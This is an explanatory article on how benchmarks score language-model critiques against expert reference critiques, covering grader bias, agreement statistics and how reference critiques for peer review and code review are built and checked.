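# Scoring model critiques against human-written reference critiques

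## What a reference critique is and why benchmarks use one

A reference critique is a criticism, written or approved by experts, of a piece of work. It serves as the standard for scoring other criticisms of the same work. Researchers use reference critiques in benchmarks that measure how well language models, the systems behind chatbots, criticize what they read. The benchmark gives a model a flawed piece of work, often a chatbot's answer, and compares the model's criticism with the reference. Benchmarks for scientific peer review and code review do the same, using real reviewers' comments as the standard.

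In an item from *CRITICEVAL* (2024), by Lan, Zhang and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot for some cool music from the 1920s, and the chatbot offers two titles, "King of the Jazz Band" and "In the Mood". The reference critique contains two complaints: Glenn Miller recorded "In the Mood" in 1939, not the 1920s, and "King of the Jazz Band" is not a recognisable song title from any era. Suppose another model critiques the same answer. Its critique also includes the 1939 error, omits the problem with the other title, and adds that the answer names no performers, which leaves the user little to search for.

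The critic is the model under test, though a person can also fill that role. An objection is one self-contained complaint. Annotators are the people who write, revise or rate reference critiques, and the grader is the model that compares the critic's text with the reference and gives the score. An objection is matched if it has a counterpart in the reference. Here the grader would count the objection about 1939 as matched and the one about performers as unmatched.

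The real critic, an open model named Qwen-72B-Chat, did worse than the imaginary one. It accepted both titles as music of the 1920s and asked for more context and examples. The grader, GPT-4, gave its critique a 2 on a ten-point scale where the reference scores 8.

### Why free text is hard to score

Some criticism is just a number or a verdict, which a program can compare directly with a human verdict. But verdicts carry little information about the criticism behind them. Two reviewers who agree on a verdict may have complained about entirely different things. Human verdicts also often differ. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers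 that the other had accepted.

Scoring the text of a critique is difficult because no single wording is right. One old remedy is to compute how similar two texts are, using shared words or numerical representations of meaning. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) tried four such measures on aesthetic critiques by nine models. Two measures put every model above the level at which human critiques agree with one another, and the other two put every model at or below it, so a researcher who had picked only one measure could have reported either result. People and model judges who rated the similarity of the content placed the models' critiques between "mostly different" and "half similar" to the human ones.

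Several quite different critiques of the same work can all be good, which is a problem even for a grader that matches meaning perfectly. In the peer-review study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, a paper's second human reviewer recovered only 25.8% of the points the first made. If one reviewer's report were the reference, a competent colleague would miss about three quarters of it.

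People can judge critiques well, but *RealCritic* (2025) notes that human grading is neither automatic nor scalable, and the 45 scientists' 469 hours of work support this. So benchmarks use a model as the grader, but it may make the same mistakes as the critic. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. A model that judges others by its own answers therefore accepts errors it would have made itself and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong.

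Adding more graders helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label pairs of sentences, and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Neither experiment involved critiques, but shared errors are a concern there too. If a grader mistakes "In the Mood" for a 1920s song, it has no basis for marking down a critic that makes the same mistake.

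### What the reference supplies

The reference is meant to give the grader facts it would otherwise lack, such as the year 1939, and a sense of how much a good critique of this particular work contains. A second case from Lan and colleagues' benchmark illustrates the latter. A user wants a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and a model replies with a repetitive list of vegetables. The critique under test is one sentence: "The recipe for Koldskål is not provided." Without a reference, GPT-4 gave this critique 8 out of 10 and praised it as succinct. With a reference that set out four separate faults and suggested repairs, GPT-4 gave it a 2. The critique is true, but the reference changed the grader's idea of how thorough it should be.

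To see whether this holds beyond single cases, researchers check whether the grader ranks critiques as people do. They usually use the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). If a grader and a person rank five critiques the same way but swap the top two, the correlation is 0.9. In 2024, Lan and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.66 when it had the reference and 0.47 when it did not, compared with 0.79 for the average human.

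Newer evidence comes from a related task, grading answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eleven open models pick the better of two answers and compared the picks with human choices. Accuracy was 73.7% with the researchers' own reference-free prompt and 79.1% with a prompt that included a reference answer and explained how to use it. An existing prompt that included the same kind of reference but gave less guidance reached only 74.0%, so much of the benefit depends on the instructions.

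References can also do harm. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a reference answer helped a model judge on questions with one correct answer. On news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, showing the judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Critiques are more like summaries than like questions with one correct answer. The direct evidence from 2024 still favours giving the grader a reference, but a reference won't necessarily help.

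### Two routes to a score

Some benchmarks have the grader give the whole critique a single score. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), which tests models that handle images as well as text, uses an anchored score, meaning that it fixes the reference critique's score at 8 and has the grader score the model's critique relative to it.

The other method compares critiques one objection at a time. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human feedback into a checklist of three to seven items, extracts the claims from the critic's text, and pairs each claim with at most one item. It calculates three numbers from the counts. For example, a critic might raise four objections when the reference contains two, with one matching pair.

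- Reference precision is the share of the critic's objections that have a counterpart in the reference, here 1/4.
- Reference recall is the share of the reference's objections that the critic also raises, here 1/2.
- F1 combines the two into their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one. It equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of objections on both sides, here 2/6, or 0.33.

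*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same formulas. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead defines "precision" as the share of the critic's statements that are factually correct, whether or not the reference contains them. A true objection that the annotators never thought of raises this kind of precision but lowers reference precision, so a low "precision" for the same critique can mean nearly opposite things in two papers.

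Both routes depend on judgements about which people may disagree, such as whether two objections make the same point. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. Reaching agreement on critiques can take several rounds. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), which deals with critiques of behavioural experiments, agreement was still low after two rounds. For critiques that pointed out structural errors, a weighted version of kappa was 0.48 after the third round and 0.77 after the fourth.

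### Why the measurement matters

The most direct use of a critique is to correct a model's output. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that a weak model solved 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems on the first attempt, and a stronger one solved 71.67%. When the stronger model revised its solutions using the weak model's critiques, it reached 75%. Bad critiques can make the output worse. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a system revised its answers on the advice of a judge that had not seen the instructions those answers had to follow. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the system was told to revise without a critique, the share was 87%.

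Critiques also help people supervise models whose work they cannot fully check, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. In an early demonstration, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) showed that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. The need has since become pressing in software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, reports that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can review thoroughly, and a model now reviews every change that OpenAI staff propose to the company's internal code. Peer review is also starting to use AI, and all 22,977 main-track submissions to the AAAI-26 conference received AI reviews.

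Organisations that rely on such reviewers need to know how good they are. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw, and the models often failed to pick the sounder one. Real proposals are harder to judge because they have several weaknesses at once and no version without them for comparison.

### When the critic finds more than the annotators did

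A reference critique works as a standard only if its writer saw at least as much in the work as the critic does, and there is good reason to think that writers often don't. In trials for their benchmark, Lan and colleagues found that annotators who wrote critiques from scratch sometimes overlooked obvious or severe problems. The human critiques that Sun and colleagues analysed contained 3.3 separate pieces of information on average, compared with 8.1 in critiques by models of that period. Some of the models' extra material was wrong, however, as annotators judged only 72% of the models' statements factual, compared with about 88% of the human ones.

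By 2026, a reviewing agent running on GPT-5.2 was scoring higher than top human reviewers. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, the scientists rated criticisms for correctness, significance and supporting evidence. On the three combined, the agent scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers still made more incorrect criticisms than that top reviewer. But about a quarter of the issues they raised were ones that no human reviewer had mentioned, so a grader using only the human reviews would have found no match for them.

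The central difficulty of the method is that a reference may leave out valid objections, so a critic that raises them may not get credit for being right. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) documents a related failure in grading answers, where a model that used its own mistaken answer as the reference penalised correct answers. An incomplete reference can mislead in a similar way even if it contains no errors.

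The imaginary critic of the jazz answer had the same problem. Its objection that the answer names no performers is true but matches nothing in the reference critique. Anyone can confirm the objection by reading the answer, which is two song titles long. Checking an objection to a manuscript of nearly 9,000 words, with supplementary files and source code, requires a scientist from the right subfield.

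## How reference critiques are written and checked

Having experts write every critique from scratch is expensive. Lan and colleagues estimated that the 3,608 critiques in their benchmark would have taken 1,350 hours and cost $28,864, based on the $8 per critique that an earlier project had paid. Most benchmark builders therefore start from text that already exists or that a model can produce cheaply, such as a draft critique, a published peer review or a bug report, and then have people or models check it. The reliability of the result depends on both the starting text and the check, since a check for one kind of error can miss other kinds.

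### Model drafts revised by people

Lan and colleagues collected about 100 inputs for each of nine tasks: translation, summarisation, question answering, general chat, replies to harmful requests, two kinds of maths problem and two kinds of programming problem. Models of differing ability answered them. GPT-4 scored the answers' quality from 1 to 7, annotators corrected the scores, and the researchers picked a low-, a medium- and a high-quality answer for each input. For most tasks they also added correct answers, which earlier work had found hard to critique.

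GPT-4-turbo then drafted the critiques. Maths and code were difficult to critique, so the researchers supplied the correct answers for those tasks, and annotators later removed any mention of those answers. The annotators came from a crowdsourcing platform, earned about $5.69 an hour, and first went through several rounds of training. For chat and question answering, where GPT-4 sometimes invented facts, the researchers urged them to check claims on the internet. Several annotators worked on each critique, and a supervising annotator combined the results. The researchers then inspected a 5% sample and sent work back until the error rate fell below a set limit.

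The average revision rate was 25.22% for critiques of a single answer, 34.83% for comparisons of two answers, and 48.37% for corrected versions of answers. A low rate could mean that GPT-4's drafts were good, or that the annotators accepted them too readily. Lan and colleagues interpret lower rates as a sign that the drafts had fewer flaws. But they concede that the drafts inevitably influenced annotators on open-ended tasks such as chat and question answering, and that this may have made the references for those tasks worse. The correlation between annotators averaged 0.79, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because people who revise the same draft will agree partly for that reason.

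One published example suggests that the checks let some muddled text through. A user asks how to make escargot, and a model explains only how to store snails in a refrigerator overnight. The reference critique correctly points out that this doesn't answer the question. But it also states that the user was not asking how to prepare or cook the snails, and its next sentence calls for steps on cleaning, preparing and cooking them.

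The argument for having annotators revise GPT-4's drafts is that it makes references more complete, because the drafts covered more points than critiques annotators wrote from scratch. But revision is better suited to catching false statements in a draft than to adding objections it lacks. To find a missing objection, an annotator has to criticise the answer afresh, which is the work the draft was meant to save.

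### Comments from real reviews

Experts in software and science write critiques as part of their normal work, so benchmark builders can collect them. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) uses the comments that engineers left on 350 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Kumar did not edit the comments or add any.

Quality control consists entirely of selecting pull requests. Kumar first scored open-source projects out of 100, with the most points for projects where a large share of review comments were substantive, and dropped any project below 60. The remaining projects supplied about 3,000 pull requests, which filters cut to 700. For example, a pull request needed at least two substantive human comments, and the project had to have accepted the change. Kumar also excluded pull requests where more than 30% of the comments came from AI reviewers, identifying AI comments by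 a known bot's account name, a stock phrase, or heavy formatting such as three or more section headings.

A final score halved the set to 350:

value = 0.25 × depth + 0.20 × complexity + 0.20 × discussion + 0.15 × tests + 0.20 × bug fix

Each component runs from 0 to 1. Depth reflects the number of substantive comments, threads and requests for changes. Complexity reflects the size and spread of the change, and discussion reflects the number of reply threads and reviewers. The last two components depend on whether the pull request touches the project's tests and whether it fixes a bug. The formula doesn't measure whether the comments are correct, so a pull request where several engineers argue at length over a mistaken objection could score very well. Kumar cites earlier work that found that about 25–32% of entries in existing code-review datasets were low-quality, even after filtering.

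Peer review offers better evidence on how often real reviewers are wrong. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the reviews from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees into single claims and had a model compare the concrete ones with the reviewed papers. The reviewed papers clearly refuted 18.2% of the claims that the model judged.

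That figure may be too high, because the model read the final version of each paper. Authors often add material in response to reviewers, so a complaint that was right about the submission can look wrong later. But the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues read manuscripts from before review and found similar rates. They judged 7.7% of the objections by each paper's top-rated human reviewer to be incorrect or unclear, and 20.9% of those by the lowest-rated one. If a benchmark uses raw peer reviews as references, probably about one in ten to one in five of their objections will be wrong.

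### Using disputes to find wrong objections

Authors can usually reply to their reviewers, and their replies show which objections they dispute. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) used these replies to filter the reviews of 3,900 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Each paper had at least three reviews, most with a reply from the authors, and a meta-review, in which a more senior reviewer sums up the discussion and recommends a decision.

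Models split each review into objections, attach the authors' replies, and group objections that concern the same point. If two reviewers contradict each other, or the authors explicitly reject an objection, a model reads the meta-review and decides who was right. Objections judged wrong are dropped, and the longest remaining one in each group becomes the reference. The reviews contained about 134,800 objections in 115,900 groups, and 108,600 remained as references.

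Disputes between reviewers exposed at least one wrong objection in 22.13% of papers, and disputes with authors did so in 75.72%. The average paper had about 35 objections, so even a small share of wrong ones would affect most papers. By review, the figures were 7.63% and 36.76%.

All of this assumes the model picks the right winner. Doctoral students in machine learning checked the results for 50 papers and put its accuracy at 81.40% for disputes between reviewers but only 66.83% for disputes with authors. Accuracy on disputes with authors was 79.76% for accepted papers and 50.03% for rejected papers, about what a coin toss would give.

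Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to meta-reviews that reject a paper without discussing the disputed point. In such cases the students tended to side with the reviewer, while the model had sided with the authors. If the students were right, the filter that was supposed to make the references more correct also removes valid objections to rejected papers, where such objections are likely to matter most.

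Meta-reviews are a weak basis for such detailed verdicts. Deng and colleagues had a model rate them from 1 to 5 on how many of the main disputed points they addressed. The average was 2.85 for papers with at least five wrong objections and 2.58 for papers with fewer. The method also depends on someone objecting to a mistaken criticism. Authors who want their paper accepted have good reason to be polite about it, and a mild reply may not register as a dispute.

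### Rating every objection

A more direct check is to have an expert judge each objection. Kim and colleagues had their 45 scientists do this on three criteria, for objections from both human and AI reviewers.

The first criterion was correctness, which required the main point to be true of the paper and clearly stated. An AI reviewer failed this criterion by complaining that a paper on air pollution had not accounted for a known bias in climate models, when the paper contains a procedure for correcting it. Scientists then rated how significant the correct objections were on a three-level scale. Another AI reviewer complained that a particle-physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. This was true, but experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep such details internal, and the scientist called the objection irrelevant. The third criterion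 was sufficient evidence, which applied only to correct objections of at least marginal significance.

For 27 of the 82 papers, a second scientist independently rated the same objections, which gave 908 objections with two ratings. The table shows how often the two scientists agreed, along with two coefficients that adjust for chance, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1.

| Criterion | Objections | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
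|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (yes or no) | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Sufficient evidence (yes or no) | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

On correctness, one coefficient suggests poor agreement and the other suggests excellent agreement, although both come from the same ratings. They differ in how much agreement they expect from chance. The figures fit a pair of raters who each call about 88.9% of objections correct. Two people who handed out labels at random in that proportion would agree whenever both happened to choose "correct" or both happened to choose "incorrect". Kappa uses this as its estimate of chance:

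chance = 0.889² + 0.111² = 0.803

kappa = (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.28

AC1 rests on the idea that raters guess only on some of the items, and its estimate of chance agreement shrinks as one label becomes more common:

chance = 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 = 0.197

AC1 = (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.82

Kim and colleagues rely mainly on AC1 because kappa is known to drop sharply when nearly all items get the same label. That is reasonable for judging whether a second rater would agree with a typical rating. But a benchmark builder who wants to remove wrong objections needs to know whether raters agree on which objections are wrong, and those are rare.

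The published counts show how hard it is to agree on which objections are wrong. Scientists rated significance only for objections they considered correct, so the 743 in the second row are those that both scientists considered correct. Raw agreement was 85.8%, or 779 objections, which leaves 36 that both considered wrong. They disagreed on the other 129. Of the 165 objections that at least one scientist considered wrong, both considered only 22% wrong.

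PeerReview Bench, the benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from these ratings, handles the disagreement by using a human reviewer's objection as a reference only if both annotators rated it correct, significant at the highest level and well evidenced. This should keep out most wrong objections, but it also removes many that one qualified scientist considered important, given that two scientists chose the same level of significance only 59.9% of the time. Only a third of the papers had a second annotator to provide this check.

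Expert ratings on this scale are hard to repeat, so some researchers use a model instead. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) built PaperSound-23K, a dataset of 23,215 objections to 989 papers submitted to ICLR. Human reviewers wrote 62.4% of the objections. GPT-5.2 wrote the rest, which the researchers added to cover concerns the human reviewers might have missed.

GPT-5.4 then rated each objection for soundness, meaning whether its premises are correct according to the paper or to knowledge in the field, as 0 (unsound), 1 (uncertain) or 2 (sound). It also rated from 0 to 3 how directly the objection challenges one of the paper's main claims, and how seriously it undermines that claim. To serve as a reference, an objection needed a 2 for soundness and at least a 2 on both of the other scales. Of the objections, 27.1% qualified, 27.9% were rated sound but were too minor or too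 far from the main claims, and 45.0% were not rated sound.

The last figure, 45.0%, is far above the error rates from the other two peer-review studies, but it includes objections that GPT-5.4 rated "uncertain", which were not necessarily wrong. More than a third of the objections came from a model, and the dataset covers only objections about whether a paper's evidence supports its claims.

To test the labels, three doctoral students with research experience in AI rated 226 objections to seven of the papers. On the final label, which records whether an objection was good enough to be a reference, the correlation averaged 0.624 between GPT-5.4 and a student and 0.597 between two students. For soundness alone, the figures were 0.654 and 0.640. GPT-5.4 agreed with these experts about as well as they agreed with each other, at least on this small sample.

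That is a good reason to use the model where the alternative is a single annotator. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the experts agreed only moderately with one another. Ryu and colleagues also use GPT-5.4 as their main grader, so the same mistake could affect both the labels and the grades. When they repeated part of the evaluation with a Gemini model as the grader, their own critic still scored highest, but the references in that test still used GPT-5.4's labels.

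### Working backwards from known defects

In software, a later bug fix is sometimes proof that a reviewer should have objected. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used this evidence to build references from SWE-Bench, a collection of bug reports and other issues from open-source projects and the code changes that resolved them.

The researchers start from each fix and look for the pull request that caused the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 first judges whether the fix repairs a fault that a more careful review of an earlier change might have prevented. The researchers then use git blame, a standard tool, to find which earlier changes produced the lines that the fix modifies. If those lines trace back to exactly one pull request, it enters the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 writes the reference comment from the original report, and the reference also includes the fix. This process kept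 584 of SWE-Bench's 2,294 issues, and 174 of a smaller set of 500 that people had already validated.

These references have a firmer basis than a reviewer's opinion because the bug appeared in practice and the project's developers fixed it. Mistakes can still occur in turning the bug into a comment. Git blame identifies the last change to each line, which may not be the change that introduced the bug. The model may also misdescribe the bug or discard one that a human reviewer could have caught. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that the model's errors carry over into the benchmark's results.

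The main limitation is that each reference records only one defect, though a large pull request may well have others. Pereira and colleagues therefore count a critic's other sensible comments separately, as valid suggestions. That category isn't easy to apply. Two software engineers and a technical director sorted 60 comments by one critic into hits on the known bug, valid suggestions and noise, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

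### Wrong objections and missing ones

The table compares the six kinds of reference. Its last column lists any step that could add objections the original writers missed.

| Benchmark or dataset | Where the objections come from | Who checks them | Measured reliability | Step that adds objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticEval (Lan and colleagues) | GPT-4-turbo drafts | Crowd annotators revise them; researchers inspect 5% | Correlation of 0.79 between annotators | Model drafts, which cover more than annotators do alone |
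| SWE-PRBench (Kumar) | Engineers' comments | Nobody checks single comments; filters select pull requests | No figure | None |
| CoCoReviewBench (Deng and colleagues) | Peer reviews | Models, using author replies and meta-reviews | 81.40% accuracy for reviewer disputes, 66.83% for author disputes | Pooling of all reviewers |
| PeerReview Bench (Kim and colleagues) | Peer reviews | Scientists from the right subfield | 85.8% agreement on correctness (kappa 0.28, AC1 0.82) | None |
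| PaperSound-23K (Ryu and colleagues) | Peer reviews and GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Correlation of 0.624 with experts, against 0.597 between experts | Model-written reviews |
| CR-Bench-v2 (Pereira and colleagues) | Bug reports and fixes | Claude Opus 4.5 selects cases and writes the comments | No figure for the references | None |

Nearly all the checking is of objections that someone has already made. A scientist who rates a list of objections can strike out the wrong ones, but can't tell from the list what the reviewers overlooked. Even PeerReview Bench, which has the most expensive check of the six, takes its references only from the human reviews, although the same scientists also approved many objections that AI reviewers raised.

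Adding more writers helps, but it doesn't show how much is still missing. Deng and colleagues sorted objections into 23 topics, such as the quality of the experiments or the originality of the method. On average, a single reviewer covered 5.10 topics, and all the reviewers of a paper together covered 9.23. Not every paper has a fault in every topic, so some of the gaps are harmless. To be safe, the benchmark scores a critic only on topics the human reviewers covered. This doesn't help when the reviewers missed a valid objection within a topic they did cover.

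Liu and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the gap. They used a method called Chao2, which ecologists developed to estimate how many species live in an area when nobody has seen them all. It relies on how many species turn up in only one sample and how many turn up in exactly two. If most turn up only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen. In its simplest form the estimate is:

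total = number seen + (number seen once)² / (2 × number seen twice)

Suppose that six reviewers each raise four objections to a paper. Sixteen objections each come from a single reviewer and four each come from two, which makes 20 distinct issues. The formula adds an estimated 16² / (2 × 4) = 32 issues that nobody has raised yet, for a total of 52. Each reviewer would then have found about 8% of the issues.

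The estimate from the real NeurIPS reviews was slightly lower, with one reviewer raising 6.4% of the distinct issues that an ever larger pool of similar reviewers would eventually raise. Only 34.3% of reviewers' claims also came up in the other committee's reviews of the same paper. At 6.4% each, three reviewers could cover at most about 19% of the issues, even if they never repeated one another. References built from three reviews could therefore lack a large share of the valid objections, though not necessarily 81%, because the total includes trivial and mistaken complaints. None of the six benchmarks measures how large that share is.

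## Grading a whole critique against its reference

The simplest way to use a reference critique is to show it to a grader alongside the model's critique and ask for a single score. CriticEval, a benchmark by Lan and colleagues, does this with GPT-4 as the grader.

The grading prompt for an ordinary critique contains the user's request, the chatbot's answer, the reference critique and the critique under test. A heading labels the reference "Score of 8". The prompt then allows the grader to go above 8 if it thinks the critique under test is better than the reference. It asks the grader to explain its judgement by comparing the two critiques, and then to give a score from 1 to 10.

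The published prompts give GPT-4 little guidance beyond that. They don't describe what a 3 or a 6 looks like, or what makes a critique good. Lan and colleagues wrote detailed rubrics for their human annotators, with criteria such as fluency and accuracy for translations, but these describe a good answer rather than a good critique.

GPT-4's explanation of its score can be informative. In the jazz example, GPT-4 correctly wrote that Qwen-72B-Chat had missed both factual errors. It described the critic's request for more context as a good suggestion, but one that wrongly assumed the titles were right. It also wrote that the critique would not improve "the translation's accuracy or fluency", although the task involved no translation. The score of 2 still seems fair, but this mistake is a reason not to treat the explanation as a reliable record of how GPT-4 reached the score.

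### What the prompt leaves open

Suppose three critics review the jazz answer, whose reference has two objections. The table shows what the prompt implies for each critic.

| Critique | Score the prompt implies | What the prompt leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raises only the 1939 error | Below 8 | How many points the missing objection costs |
| Raises both objections | 8 | Whether clearer wording or better advice earns more |
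| Raises both and adds that the answer names no performers | Above 8, if the grader thinks this is better | Whether a true but minor addition makes a critique better, and by how much |

The published examples give some idea of how GPT-4 fills these gaps. Omissions can lower a score sharply. GPT-4 called the one-sentence koldskål critique accurate but gave it a 2 for its omissions, the same score as the jazz critique, which found no errors. Sun and colleagues object that the scores GPT-4 gives directly have no detailed calculation behind them. These two cases illustrate the problem, since someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell which critic had found the main fault.

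For a critique that equals the reference, the closest example is a corrected translation. A model had revised a Chinese translation of a sentence about rebels capturing the entrenchments of Speen Hill. GPT-4 considered the revision on a par with the reference version and gave it an 8, while noting that the reference might be slightly more specific about the trenches. (The paper prints the same Chinese sentence as both the original and the revision. This is probably a printing mistake, since GPT-4's explanation quotes an original with different wording.)

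In a third example, the critique raises an objection that the reference lacks. Two models had translated into Chinese a sentence about the composer Milhaud's use of jazz idioms in a suite for clarinet, violin and piano. Translation A turned the clarinet into a flute. Translation B turned it into a trombone and the suite into a quartet. The reference lists these errors and prefers A. The critic, a small model called InternLM-7B-Chat, also preferred A, but its critique wrongly described A's instruments as correct. Its extra objection was that B mistranslates "jazz idioms".

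GPT-4 accepted the extra objection as correct. It then faulted the critic for not noticing that A's version of the same phrase is also imprecise, which the reference doesn't mention either. It also said the critic had ignored the quartet error, although the critic had quoted the phrase containing it as a mistranslation. It gave the critique a 4.

In at least this case, the grader compared the critique with the reference and also judged objections by looking at the translations themselves. This gives a critic some chance of credit for a valid objection that the annotators missed. But that credit depends on GPT-4's own knowledge and ability to spot errors, which the reference was supposed to make less important.

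Many real critiques will miss some of the reference's objections and add others, like the imaginary critic who raised the 1939 error and the missing performers but overlooked the other title. The prompt has no rule for weighing omissions against additions. A grader could justify a 5 by noting that the critic found half of the known errors, or an 8 by noting that it raised as many valid objections as the reference.

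### Which scores use a reference

CriticEval tests four skills, which Lan and colleagues call dimensions. Three have a text score based on a reference, and all four have a score that a program can calculate without comparing texts.

| Dimension | What the model does | Reference for the text score | Other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Critiques one answer and rates it | A critique | Correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings |
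| Comparison | Critiques two answers and picks the better one | A comparison of the two answers | Share of pairs where the model picks the same answer as people |
| Correction | Rewrites an answer using a critique | A corrected answer (language tasks only) | Share of maths and programming answers that are right after the rewrite |
| Meta-feedback | Rates another model's critique | None | Correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings |

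For comparison, the model sees each pair of answers twice, the second time in reverse order, and has to pick the right one both times. This prevents a model from doing well by favouring whichever answer comes first.

An output's text score can differ from its other scores. InternLM-7B-Chat picked the better translation of the Milhaud sentence, which is what the preference test measures, but its written critique got a 4 because the reasons were poor.

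For two of the other scores, the model under test still receives the reference critiques as input. In meta-feedback, it sees the reference next to the critique it has to rate. In the main correction results, it uses the reference critique to rewrite the answer. This makes a large difference on the language tasks, where the average text score for corrections was 7.12 with the reference critique, 5.48 with the model's own critique and 5.16 with none.

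This affects the benchmark's headline number, the plain average of the three text scores. A third of that number measures how well a model follows a good critique that someone else provided. This skill is useful, but a model can have it without being able to find the faults itself.

### Where the 8 comes from

Lan and colleagues took the anchor from *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023), which tests chatbots on 683 questions in Chinese and grades their answers rather than critiques. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer whose score is fixed at 8. The instructions to GPT-4 divide the scale into five bands and describe how an answer in each band compares with the reference.

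The bands and the anchor were meant to make the grader less generous. With a more general prompt, GPT-4 gave many more 9s and 10s than people did, which made strong models hard to tell apart. It gave far fewer when the prompt included the bands and the anchor, and its score distribution moved closer to the human one.

The anchor had a small and mixed effect on which answers came out ahead. With it, the average correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores rose only from 0.618 to 0.628, and when Liu and colleagues turned the scores into verdicts on pairs of answers, agreement with people fell from 75.1% to 72.4%. Both figures ended up above where they started, at 0.638 and 75.3%, only after they also had GPT-4 assess qualities such as correctness and clarity separately. The evidence that the anchor puts scores in a more sensible range is therefore much stronger than the evidence that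 it helps the grader recognise better work.

CriticEval kept the 8, but its published prompts don't include the five bands. A grader scoring a critique above 8 therefore has no description of how a 9 differs from a 10.

AlignBench also describes a question whose reference answer was Japan when the correct answer was India. GPT-4 graded according to the reference, although it answered "India" when asked the question directly. In the same way, a mistaken objection in a reference critique could lower the score of a critic that was right to leave it out.

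### The 2024 results

Lan and colleagues tested 35 models, all now long out of date. The table gives text scores for some of them and for human annotators who wrote critiques without a model's draft. The annotators' overall score is the average of their other three scores.

| Critic | Feedback | Comparison | Correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.69 | 7.81 |
| GLM-4 | 7.49 | 6.80 | 8.10 | 7.46 |
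| Qwen-Max | 6.65 | 6.55 | 8.21 | 7.14 |
| Claude-instant | 5.88 | 5.76 | 7.72 | 6.45 |
| InternLM2-20B | 6.03 | 5.10 | 7.48 | 6.20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.21 | 4.92 | 7.55 | 5.89 |
| Human annotators | 5.61 | 5.22 | 6.63 | 5.82 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 3.44 | 3.21 | 6.02 | 4.22 |

(The paper's more detailed results put GPT-4-turbo's comparison score at 8.04, which would make its overall score 7.86.)

Lan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was slightly worse than their references, because its average of 7.81 is below the references' 8, but they assigned that 8 rather than measuring it. Scores also varied widely with the quality of the answer being critiqued. On feedback, GPT-4-turbo scored 8.39 for critiques of low-quality answers, 7.86 for high-quality answers and 6.07 for correct ones. By the grader's scores, it did better than the references when there was plenty to criticise, and much worse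 when there was little or nothing.

Surprisingly, human annotators working alone scored about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo in the table and two points below GPT-4-turbo. Yet they did better than GPT-4-turbo on the other three scores that Lan and colleagues report for them. Their ratings of answers correlated at 0.68 with the benchmark's human ratings, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4-turbo. They picked the better answer in 60.7% of pairs, compared with 57.3% for GPT-4-turbo, and 75.7% of their corrected maths and programming answers were right, compared with 69.7%.

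Lan and colleagues say the text scores were low because the annotators tended to write brief, general comments, which contained fewer mistakes than GPT-4's but left more out. That fits the koldskål example, where brevity was heavily penalised. But GPT-4 also drafted the references and did the grading, so its critiques may have had an advantage simply because they resembled the references. The scores alone can't separate these explanations, but they do show that an 8 on this scale is well above what these annotators wrote unaided.

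### Comparing scores across tasks

Every reference gets an 8, however good it is. If the references for one task are weak, critics can reach an 8 more easily on that task, which makes them look better.

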